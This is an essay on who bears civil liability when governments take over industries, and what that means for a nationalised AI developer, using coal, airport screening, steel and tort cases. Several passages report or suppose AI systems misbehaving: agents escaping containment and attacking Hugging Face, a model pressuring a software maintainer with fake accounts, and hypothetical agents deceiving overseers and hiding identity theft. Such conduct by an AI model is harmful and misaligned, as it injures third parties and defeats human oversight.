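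Lord Robens, the National Coal Board's chairman and a former Labour politician, blamed the Aberfan disaster on a spring he said was unknown, though villagers had known about it all their lives. The board had privately accepted liability before the public inquiry opened, yet it contested the facts for much of the 76 days of hearings. The inquiry's report, as quoted in Johnes and McLean's *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster*, called the board's legal liability "incontestable and uncontested".

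The board first offered each bereaved family £50 and later raised this to £500. Heath's *Aberfan families offered just pounds 50* puts the total paid at £160,000, including money for traumatised survivors and damaged property. State ownership does not explain the low sums, because £500 was in line with other payments at the time for the death of a child. Still, £160,000 was probably a minor expense for an organisation with more than 400,000 employees.

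The public gave about £1.75 million to a disaster fund, roughly eleven times what the board paid. In 1968 the government pressed the fund's trustees into contributing £150,000 towards removing the board's remaining tips above the village. The victims' charity thus paid nearly as much towards the board's costs as the board had paid the victims. A post on an American Geophysical Union blog calls this "unquestionably unlawful" (AGU, 2016). A later government returned the £150,000 in 1997 without interest, and the Welsh Assembly added £1.5 million in 2007.

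Nobody was prosecuted, dismissed or demoted. Robens offered to resign, but the minister refused, and papers released thirty years later showed that Robens had settled the wording of the minister's reply himself. Ministers wanted to keep him because they believed only he could shrink the coal industry without provoking strikes. The board's director of production, whom the inquiry had criticised for his ignorance of tip stability, was promoted to the main board.

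McLean argues that the ministry responsible for the board protected it. A contractor offered to clear the tips for a fifth of the board's estimate if he could sell the coal in them. Officials advised the minister to refuse, partly because the contractor's coal would undercut the board's price.

A private owner might not have been more careful. In 1913 an explosion killed 439 miners at the privately owned Senghenydd colliery, in the same coalfield as Aberfan, and magistrates fined the manager £24 and the company £10. Public ownership added a conflict of interest at Aberfan, because the ministers who could have punished the board's leaders also needed them. A government that depended on a single AI laboratory for its defence would have the same reason to be lenient.

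Regulation seems to have done more than damages to prevent another disaster. Parliament put the inquiry's recommendations on tips into law in 1969, and AGU sees the fact that Britain has had no similar disaster since as a sign that they worked.

The government sold most of the remaining mines in 1994 but kept the industry's old liabilities. In 1998 the High Court found that the board, by then called British Coal, had negligently exposed miners to dust. The government later estimated that compensation for lung disease and for hand injuries from vibrating tools would reach about £4.1 billion. No private mining company could plausibly have paid that much. State ownership did little to make the board careful, but it ensured that there was money to compensate victims.

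### American airport screening after September 2001

Before September 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening their passengers, and most hired private security firms, often the cheapest available. Pay was so low that annual staff turnover at many large airports exceeded 100%. On 11 September, nineteen hijackers passed through their checkpoints and killed nearly 3,000 people. The rules allowed passengers to carry short knives, so the screeners may not have missed anything they had been told to stop.

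Ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed a law creating the Transportation Security Administration. The Senate had passed its version 100 to 0. The new agency had a year to put federal screeners in more than 400 airports, and it hired over 40,000 people to do so.

After the September 11 attacks, the US federal government took over airport passenger screening but did not buy the companies that had been doing it. One of them, Huntleigh USA, sued for the value of its lost business. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused it compensation because it found that the government had not taken Huntleigh's contracts for its own use, even though the new law left no market for private screening. An AI developer might also be refused compensation if Congress moved frontier research to a public laboratory and banned it everywhere else.

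A passenger injured by a private airport screener could sue the firm, but one injured by a federal screener must normally sue the United States, which accepts liability for only some kinds of wrong. Federal law bars many claims over deliberate misconduct, such as assault, unless the employee counts as a law enforcement officer. Nadine Pellegrino sued over a 2006 confrontation with screeners at Philadelphia's airport, but it was 2019 before an appeals court decided that screeners did count and that her case could go ahead.

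Federal screening has lasted for a quarter of a century. Airports may ask for private screeners under federal supervision, and about twenty have them, including San Francisco's. In 2015, news outlets reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The Secretary of Homeland Security removed the agency's acting head almost at once. Testing by an inspector outside the agency, along with publicity, led to his removal without a lawsuit, whereas no senior official lost his job over the deaths at Aberfan.

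### British Steel, 2025 to 2026

The Chinese company Jingye bought British Steel in 2020, including the Scunthorpe plant, which has Britain's last two working blast furnaces. By March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. It turned down a government offer of £500 million towards replacing the blast furnaces with electric ones, and announced plans to close them. Blast furnaces are difficult and expensive to restart once they have cooled down.

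The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) describes how quickly the government changed its mind. On 28 March officials advised ministers not to stop the closure, because they saw "no affordable solution". Three days later they learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled and cargoes diverted. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed an emergency statute the same day.

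According to its official notes, the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister direct a steel company to keep using its equipment, sign contracts, make payments and stay out of insolvency proceedings. Disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A minister who thinks a company might not comply can take control of its plant. Officials barred representatives of Jingye, which still owned all of British Steel's shares, from the site and the company's accounts.

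By the end of January 2026 ministers had issued 17 instructions, and the intervention had cost £377 million. Most of this was loans to British Steel, which the National Audit Office doubts the company can repay. The auditors also found that the government had intervened without a clear exit strategy.

Two clauses of the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* affect who is liable for an injury. Whatever the minister does while in control counts as the company's own act, unless the minister says otherwise in writing. No one can be sued for anything they did to comply with a direction. The minister may compensate people who lose money as a result, but does not have to.

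If a minister ordered a company to keep using a furnace despite a known fault, and it injured a worker, the company could argue that it had only obeyed. The worker might then have to rely on the minister's discretion. If the company had instead run the furnace carelessly, that defence should fail, because directions must be aimed at "continued and safe use" and none would have required the carelessness. The British statute treats the minister's acts as the company's, which is nearly the reverse of Ault's case, where Brandeis excused the company and left the government liable for what its own managers had done.

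Molten steel erupted at British Steel in May 2025 and injured an employee. By the end of that month the company had recorded 9.83 safety incidents per million hours for the year, against an industry average of 5.54. Old equipment and years of poor maintenance probably explain much of this record, so it is weak evidence of how well the government runs the company.

The UK government took ownership of British Steel fifteen months after taking control of it. The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) became law on 15 July, and the government announced the next day that the company was publicly owned. The government wanted to save jobs and secure a domestic supply of steel for construction and defence, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026).

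Jingye's compensation for British Steel is unsettled. A minister told the House of Commons that an independent valuer would decide the amount, which "could be nil" (Westminster Brief, *British Steel*, 2026). Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion. It has begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). In late August, it was still demanding payment for all its losses (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026).

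According to Westminster Brief, the House of Lords amended the 2026 law so that the valuer must take environmental and health and safety liabilities into account. A rule like this makes the old owners pay for past harm by lowering the price they receive. Applying it to an AI developer with large lawsuits pending would preserve some of liability's deterrent effect, even if the state took over the company's debts. But the rule can deter owners only if they expect it in advance, and an emergency statute gives them no warning.

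### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Industry | Reason for the takeover | Legal form | What owners received | Whom an injured person could sue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | Wartime freight jam | Temporary federal operation | Rent based on past income | The federal operator, but not for penalties | Owners got the lines back in 1920 |
| US atomic energy | Control of bomb material and secrets | State monopoly using contractors | Payment for some patents | The United States, and in principle its contractors | Private reactors after 1954, weapons still federal |
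| British coal | Election promise to rebuild the industry | Public corporation | Government stock | The corporation | Sale in 1994, with old liabilities left to the state |
| US airport screening | Terrorist attack | Federal agency | Nothing for lost business | The United States | Still federal at most airports |
| British Steel | Imminent closure of the furnaces | Ministerial control, then ownership | Undecided | The company, except for acts a minister had ordered | In state ownership since July 2026 |

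In all five cases, injured people still had someone to sue, at least in theory. Legislatures largely decided who that was, sometimes in very little time. If a government took over an AI developer in an emergency, officials would probably settle the liability rules within days, while worrying mainly about keeping control of the models.

These cases are much weaker evidence of whether a state would keep AI development slow. The governments wanted to keep trains and furnaces running and to build more bombs, and they appointed managers who could do that. Under a slowdown treaty, officials would have to judge a state laboratory partly by what it had refrained from building, and nobody gained experience of that in these takeovers.

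AI developers also depend unusually heavily on a small number of people. When a railway worker quit in 1918, the track and trains stayed behind, but a senior AI researcher who leaves takes much of the knowledge a rival needs. Many hold shares in their employer, so a takeover at a low price would give them a reason to leave. A secrecy law like the one from 1946 might stop them from publishing or working abroad, but it could not make them work well for the government.

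Physical control also counts for less with AI. At Scunthorpe, officials could secure the furnaces by keeping the owner's representatives off the site. Guarding a data centre does not secure model weights that someone has already copied. Atomic secrets are the better comparison, and Soviet spies had obtained some of the most important ones before Congress passed the 1946 act.

The compensation formulas from the older cases would also suit a frontier developer poorly, because most of its value rests on expected growth. The government based the railroads' rent on their income over the previous three years. By that measure, the owners of a developer that had lost money for most of that period might receive nothing, even if buyers would pay $900 billion for it. The owners would go to court, and the dispute could last longer than the emergency.

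A takeover of frontier AI would be quicker to organise because there are only a few developers, compared with 800 coal companies or the 165 railroad systems named in one federal wage order. But if the state ran every frontier laboratory, courts judging negligence would have no other firms to compare its conduct with.

The railroad rule on timing would be awkward to apply too. Under Ault, the company was liable for claims that arose before federal control, and the government for claims that arose during it. That rule suits a train wreck, which happens on a single date, but a flaw in an AI model may cause an injury months after training. A private developer might train a model in March, the government might take over in June, and the model might injure someone in September because of a flaw in its training. Under Ault, the government would probably be the defendant because it was operating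 the model when the injury happened. It could reply that it had not trained the model, and if a court accepted that, the victim would have to sue a company that might no longer have any assets.

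## Why does civil liability weaken when the state is the developer?

Suing a government that runs an AI developer can be less effective than suing a company, even when the government is the right defendant. In the United States, the government's consent to be sued excludes several of the rules that make liability effective against companies, and a damages award hurts officials much less than it hurts shareholders. How much this matters depends on how well liability restrains private developers, which legal scholars dispute.

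### How liability could restrain a company

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, while strangers bear most of the risk that it will help a terrorist build a bioweapon. If the developer had to pay for such harms, it would have a financial reason to take that risk into account.

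Ordinary negligence law achieves only part of this, because courts ask rather narrow questions about care. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm even if it had used those techniques, so it would have to consider both questions. It would also have a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet.

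Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill with a narrower rule. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims may be unable to identify anything the developer did wrong. Under the bill, the original developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

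Weil would also make insurance compulsory. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover the developer or its investors put up enough capital instead. This brings in a more cautious decision-maker, but Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that existing policies tend to top out at around $10 billion.

Weil illustrates his proposal for punitive damages in near misses with an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further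 $20 million in punitive damages.

American courts could not easily make such an award today. They normally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and constitutional limits make them wary of awards many times the victim's loss. Weil's award would be 200 times the loss. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, and that juries' estimates of the risk need only be roughly right on average for developers to take the awards into account.

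### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Weil's 2024 essay responds to van der Merwe and colleagues, who want tort law to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI properly, and to support that regulation afterwards. Besides the limit on what a company can pay, they worry about a kind of winner's curse, in which the developers most eager to release a model are the ones that most underestimate its dangers. The threat of damages does little to slow a company that sincerely believes nothing will go wrong.

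Liability may also discourage developers from learning about risks, because investigating a danger creates documents that a plaintiff can later use against them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this especially troubling because society depends on developers to discover what their models might do. He prefers negligence to strict liability, but would have courts add a malfunction rule that lets a victim put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaved in a way closely resembling a crime or deliberate wrong. He still concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently necessary.

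AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways, and that different rules in dozens of states would burden small developers most. Weil replies that regulators face the same technical questions with less information, before any system has failed.

Van der Merwe and his colleagues have the stronger argument about catastrophes under current law, because near-miss damages are still only a proposal. But they also note, in tort law's favour, that an industry can influence a single agency more easily than the many judges who decide tort cases in many states. This point becomes more important under state control. If the same government owns the developer and runs the agency, courts may be the only independent institution an injured person can turn to.

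### A lawsuit and a bill aimed at private developers

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

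California's case against OpenAI could deter developers without compensating anyone. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and it wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Hugging Face would have to sue separately to recover its losses. Florida's case against OpenAI over ChatGPT is closer to the kind of liability Weil has in mind. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that it includes negligence and strict liability claims and seeks damages as well as penalties.

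California could not have brought its case against a federal agency that had run the same agents. A state generally cannot fine a federal agency, enforce a subpoena against it or make it follow state law unless Congress has consented. Ohio sued the US Department of Energy over hazardous waste at the Fernald uranium plant, and in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) the Supreme Court held that Congress had not consented to fines for past violations. Congress changed the hazardous-waste law a few months later so that states could collect such fines.

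Liability is also part of the strongest AI safety bill now before Congress, the SAFE AI Act. Three members of the House of Representatives announced the idea in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and have since published a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims would apparently not need to show that the developer intended those actions. The draft would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, so it combines a slowdown with stronger lawsuits against companies that remain private. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

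Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or badly disrupted critical infrastructure.

None of these rules would automatically apply to a state developer. American courts treat the federal government as immune from suit unless Congress has unmistakably waived that immunity. A statute that made "developers" liable without expressly waiving immunity would probably not let anyone sue a federal AI laboratory.

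### One precaution under different owners

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by $400 million (4% of $10 billion), so it is worth twice its price to society. A company that would have to pay for the whole accident should buy it.

A company with only $2 billion to lose would save just 4% of that, or $80 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 million on the precaution. Weil's insurance requirement is meant to solve this problem. If the law made the company insure itself for the full $10 billion, an insurer that could observe the precaution should be willing to charge about $400 million less, which is more than the precaution costs.

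A federal agency, by contrast, would pay for the precaution from its own appropriation, but damages for its victims would usually come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account that Congress created in 1956. Agencies generally do not have to repay the fund for tort awards, so buying the precaution would cost the agency $200 million and save its budget nothing. Its staff might still insist on the precaution because they cared about safety or feared a scandal, but the threat of damages would give them very little extra reason to do so.

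This comparison suggests that state control would reduce deterrence most for large accidents that a private developer could still pay for. A $10 billion accident would worry a developer valued at hundreds of billions, and the developer could cover the damages. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, ordinary damages already give a private company too little incentive to take care, so nationalisation would reduce deterrence less.

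### What the Federal Tort Claims Act leaves out

Before 1946, someone injured by a careless federal employee usually had to ask Congress for compensation through a private bill. The Federal Tort Claims Act replaced most of those bills with lawsuits. The United States is now liable for the negligent or wrongful acts of its employees if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where they acted. The act sets no general cap on compensation and the government will not go bankrupt, so a person who proves that a federal doctor or driver was careless can collect in full.

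The Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow strict liability. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a North Carolina family sued over damage to their property from the sonic boom of Air Force planes on a training flight. They could not show that the Air Force had planned or carried out the flight carelessly. An appeals court let them rely on the state's rule of strict liability for very dangerous activities. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two, because Congress had consented to suits only over a "negligent or wrongful act". A state that classed frontier AI as abnormally dangerous could hold OpenAI strictly liable, but not a federal laboratory doing the same work.

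This matters more for AI than for aircraft, because the act covers only the conduct of government employees, and an AI agent is almost certainly not one. If a government AI agent stole identities, the victims would have to find an official whose carelessness had allowed it, even if Congress had passed a rule for private developers like the one in the SAFE AI Act. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule might work better against the government because it is a way to prove negligence. Courts already let victims use a similar rule against the government when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness.

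The act also forbids punitive damages, which are Weil's remedy for uninsurable risks. If a federal agency had run the drug trial in his example, the participants could recover their $10 million but none of the $2 billion for the catastrophe that nearly happened.

A federal judge hears these cases without a jury, which is a smaller loss. A judge may handle technical evidence better than a jury, and Weil's theory depends more on a fair estimate of the risk than on a jury making it. But some plaintiffs would trust a jury more because the government does not appoint it.

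Procedural rules make large cases harder to bring. An injured person must first submit a claim to the agency, normally within two years, and give it six months to respond. Courts generally require every claimant to do this individually, which makes class actions very difficult. If a worm escaped from a federal AI laboratory and damaged a million computers, most of their owners would probably never file. The act also caps lawyers' fees at 25% of a court award, below the third or more that American injury lawyers often charge, so fewer lawyers would take a risky case. An injured person also cannot sue the careless official personally, because a 1988 law makes the United States the defendant instead.

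### The Texas City explosion

The act's most important gap is the discretionary function exception, which bars claims over an official's exercise of discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The Supreme Court first interpreted the exception after one of the worst industrial accidents in American history.

After the Second World War, the US government was responsible for feeding people in occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. Shipping food was impractical, so it sent fertiliser instead. Officials reopened 15 idle munitions plants, where contractors followed the army's plans to make ammonium nitrate, which was already familiar there as an ingredient of explosives. Workers coated the grains in a mixture that included wax, packed them in paper bags while they were still hot, and sent them to ports by rail. The bags were labelled as fertiliser, with no warning that the contents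 could explode.

By the morning of 16 April 1947, about 1,850 tons of the fertiliser were aboard the French ship *Grandcamp* in the harbour at Texas City, Texas. Smoke appeared in the hold shortly after eight. The crew closed the hatches and turned on steam to smother the fire, but the ship exploded just after nine. A second ship, the *High Flyer*, which carried about 1,000 tons of fertiliser and 2,000 tons of sulphur, caught fire and blew up early the next morning. The explosions killed more than 560 people, including nearly all of the town's volunteer firefighters, and injured about 3,000.

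Some 300 lawsuits followed, with claims totalling $200 million. The courts chose as a test case the suit brought by the family of Henry Dalehite, a ship's captain who had died on the waterfront. The trial judge found that the government had been negligent in almost everything it did, including adopting the export programme without properly investigating the danger, letting the plants bag the fertiliser too hot, choosing unsuitable bags and coating, and failing to label the fertiliser or supervise its loading. He awarded the family $75,000. An appeals court unanimously reversed the judgment.

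In June 1953 the Supreme Court also ruled against the family in *Dalehite v. United States*, by four votes to three. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that the exception covered both the original decision to export fertiliser and the plans and specifications for carrying out the programme, including the temperature of the bags, because officials had weighed cost, speed and safety in choosing them. It also protected subordinates who followed those plans. "Where there is room for policy judgment and decision there is discretion", Reed wrote. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, complaining that the old rule that the king can do no wrong had been changed only to make the government liable for little wrongs.

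Congress paid some of the victims. In a 1955 law, passed more than eight years after the explosions, it accepted responsibility as a matter of compassion and limited each award to $25,000. By 1957 the government had made 1,394 awards worth nearly $17 million, an average of about $12,000. The total was less than a tenth of what the plaintiffs had claimed, though claims are usually higher than proven losses.

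The Texas City case closely resembles what might happen with a state AI developer. The government made a dangerous product in a hurry, under central direction and for reasons of national policy. Almost every mistake was part of a plan that an official had approved.

### When officials have room for judgment

Later decisions clarified the discretionary function exception. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a two-month-old boy caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that their own regulations required. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, because an official has no discretion to ignore a specific, binding rule. If a rule leaves officials a choice, the exception covers only the kind of choice that involves public policy.

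The discretionary function exception still protects the government from many claims. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), federal regulators had become involved in the daily business of a troubled Texas savings bank, advising on hiring, lawsuits and asset sales. A shareholder blamed them for the bank's losses, but the Court held that even day-to-day decisions count as discretionary if they can involve policy. After Hurricane Katrina, a trial judge found that the Army Corps of Engineers had worsened the flooding by negligently letting a shipping channel near New Orleans erode, but an appeals court decided in 2012 that the exception protected the Corps.

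A private AI developer that refused to spend $200 million to prevent $400 million of expected harm would look negligent and might be liable even under the ordinary rule. A federal laboratory that made the same choice could answer that it had weighed safety against its budget and the need to keep up with China. Courts often treat decisions about how to spend limited resources as policy. The laboratory's defence might be stronger the more deliberately officials had chosen to accept the risk.

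A binding safety rule could restore liability. If a regulation banned testing models with a live internet connection and a federal laboratory did so anyway, the laboratory could not claim to have exercised discretion. But this gives a government that writes its own rules a reason to leave them vague.

### War and secrecy

The act also excludes claims arising in a foreign country and claims arising from combat "during time of war". Courts have interpreted the combat exception broadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, equipped with a computerised air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Families sued the United States and the system's manufacturers. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, even though Congress had never declared war on Iran. A state AI developer that worked mainly for the armed forces could expect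 similar protection for its most dangerous uses.

A claim that avoids all of these exceptions can still fail for lack of evidence. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report contained military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal although no judge had read the report. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what a trial judge had awarded them. When the report became public decades later, it revealed little about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields that might have prevented an engine fire.

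Plaintiffs suing over AI would need training records, test results and logs of what the system did. Bonta has had trouble getting such evidence from a private company, but he can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce it. If a state laboratory successfully claimed that such records were state secrets, no court would order their release, however badly the victims needed them.

### Do damages change what officials do?

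Even if Congress removed every exception, a second problem would remain. Weil argues that officials respond more to political than to economic incentives, so the prospect of damages is unlikely to sway them even where the government has given up its immunity.

*Making Government Pay* (2000), by the law professor Daryl Levinson, argues that damages do not deter governments the way they deter companies. When a company pays damages, its profits fall and its owners can punish the managers. An official does not keep the money that careful conduct saves, and taxpayers hardly notice what carelessness costs them. A $10 billion judgment would come to about $29 for each person in the United States. The paper also suggests that compensation can backfire, because paying angry victims may quiet the people most likely to pressure the government to stop the harm.

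The evidence from American police forces is mixed. *Police Indemnification* (2014), by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, found that officers in dozens of forces personally paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases. This fits Levinson's theory, since hardly anyone responsible for the harm paid for it. But Schwartz's *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) describes a few departments that studied the claims against them and found problems with training, supervision and particular officers that internal complaints had missed.

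Insurers can turn the risk of liability into financial pressure on public bodies. John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) found that insurers required some small towns to change their policies on matters such as the use of force. Maywood, California, disbanded its police department in 2010 after losing its insurance. However, the federal government does not normally buy liability insurance, so no insurer could demand changes at a federal AI laboratory.

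A federal hospital provides better evidence against Weil's claim. In the late 1980s, after losing two malpractice cases that cost more than $1.5 million, the veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, began to investigate mistakes systematically and tell patients about them, including patients who would never have found out. Steve Kraman and Ginny Hamm described the results in *Risk Management: Extreme Honesty May Be the Best Policy* (1999). The Treasury paid awards against the hospital, so its managers had reacted to something other than a smaller budget. Lawsuits also bring publicity, take up staff time and force people to explain themselves under oath.

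Weil's claim is therefore too strong for routine harms. Hospitals and police forces face many similar lawsuits and can learn from them in public. A state AI laboratory might also learn from thousands of complaints about a model that gave people bad medical advice. Weil's claim is more convincing for harms from rare disasters and secret work, where there would be few earlier cases to learn from and officials could keep the evidence out of court. These are also the harms that make governments consider taking control of AI.

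Weil acknowledges that nationalisation would weaken most administrative regulation too, since one part of the government would have to enforce rules against another. Replacing lawsuits with a regulator would not by itself solve the problem.

### Immunity is a choice

Other countries have different rules on when people can sue the state. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 made the government liable for its employees' torts much as if it were a private person. The act contains no general exception for discretionary decisions, although judges are reluctant to second-guess policy when they decide whether an official owed anyone a duty of care. English courts can award punitive damages for oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional conduct by government servants, but not for ordinary carelessness.

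The British case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) offers a useful comparison with AI. In 1962 seven young offenders escaped from a work camp on an island while the three officers in charge were asleep. They took one yacht and damaged another, whose owners sued the Home Office. The Home Office argued that public policy protected it from liability. The House of Lords rejected this defence and held that officials could owe a duty of care to people nearby whose property the escapers were likely to damage.

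The principle could matter for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity test of an Anthropic model with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted, so there was nothing to compensate. If the code had caused damage, the owners of the affected computers could have sued the government, arguing that it had failed to contain something under its control. They would still have had to prove negligence, and English law makes it hard to recover purely financial losses. An American agency running the same test would also have tried to invoke the discretionary function exception by presenting the internet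 connection as a policy choice about how realistic the test should be.

France goes further and accepts liability without fault for some dangerous state activities. In March 1916 a store of grenades and other munitions exploded at a fort in Saint-Denis, outside Paris, killing 33 people and injuring 81. The army had piled up the explosives close to houses because of the war. In the *Regnault-Desroziers* decision of 1919, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the state must compensate the neighbours. They did not have to prove carelessness, because the army had exposed them to more danger than neighbours normally have to accept.

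The facts resemble those in Dalehite, but the outcome was the opposite. A French court might extend the principle to a state AI laboratory, but none appears to have done so yet. The French rule compensates victims better than it deters officials, since the money still comes from public funds and Levinson's objection applies equally.

China's State Compensation Law, in effect since 1995, covers specified wrongs by administrative and criminal-justice bodies, such as unlawful detention and violence, but not military activities. Families of people killed receive 20 times the average annual wage, or about 2.5 million yuan ($350,000) at 2024 wages. For damaged property, the law generally covers only direct losses. An injured person usually has to apply first to the body that caused the harm, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. Unlike American law, the Chinese law requires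 the agency, after paying, to recover some or all of the money from employees who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. If agencies enforced this rule consistently, officials would have a personal reason to be careful, but they might also have a stronger reason to hide their mistakes.

Unlike a government agency, a state-owned Chinese company can normally be sued under the ordinary civil code. Victims could also sue Britain's National Coal Board like any other company. The legal form of a nationalised developer could therefore matter as much as its ownership.

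Congress could write similar choices into a law that nationalised an American developer. For example, it could make the government strictly liable for harm caused by the developer's models, or remove the discretionary function exception for decisions about their safety. It could also make the developer pay awards from its own budget, as the US Postal Service does. But a developer that the government considered vital could ask Congress to replace the money. Legislators acting in an emergency would also be reluctant to accept claims whose size nobody could estimate.

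## Who is liable when state and company share control?

Most forms of state control short of full ownership leave in place a company that victims can try to sue. Whether they can collect depends on what officials told the company to do and on what Congress put in writing beforehand.

The differences are easiest to see with a single accident. Suppose a developer is testing an unfinished model, and it escapes through a flaw in the test environment that an engineer had reported but managers had put off fixing. The model damages machinery in factories across the United States, costing their owners $10 billion. If the developer were private and worth several hundred billion dollars, the owners would have a strong negligence claim and a defendant that could pay.

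### A private company under a treaty cap

Under an international slowdown, the state might only cap the computing power that developers use for training. A developer that stayed under the cap might argue that it had therefore taken reasonable care. Complying with a safety rule does not by itself prove reasonable care, and here it would be weak evidence. The cap limits how capable a model may become, whereas this accident happened because managers left a hole in the containment. Similarly, a driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be careless by texting. The developer would have a stronger defence if inspectors had examined and approved the test environment itself.

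Federal regulation may do little to protect a defendant from liability, as *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) shows. In November 1974, plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma. She died in a car crash that month, and her estate sued the company, which argued that it had largely complied with federal safety rules. A jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal control of nuclear safety did not stop a state from imposing punitive damages.

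Congress can displace state tort law. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court confirmed that state law gives way only when it conflicts with the Constitution, a valid federal statute or a treaty. One such statute is the PREP Act, which the US health secretary used in March 2020 to shield manufacturers of Covid-19 treatments and devices from tort suits, except in cases of wilful misconduct (Class and Greenspoon, *Defending the Producers*, 2020). A law implementing a slowdown could give similar protection to every developer that stayed under the cap.

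Most tort claims would probably survive if the law did not mention them. Bloomberg Law's *Tyson Foods Loses Appeal in Worker's Covid-19 Death Lawsuit* (2025) reports on a family who blamed the company for a worker's fatal infection. Tyson argued that the federal poultry inspection law overrode the family's negligence claims, but an appeals court disagreed because that law is about food safety. A cap on training likewise has little to do with containment, so it would probably not override claims over containment failures.

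The factory owners might argue that a more capable monitoring model would have caught the escape, but that claim would probably fail anyway. If the cap prohibited the developer from training such a model, state law could not make the developer liable for obeying the cap.

### A company following orders

A president might use the Defense Production Act to order a developer to do particular work. Section 707 of the act protects everyone from damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This could matter a good deal in a slowdown, because it is doubtful that the act lets a president restrict AI training. Section 707 is also permanent, unlike most of the act.

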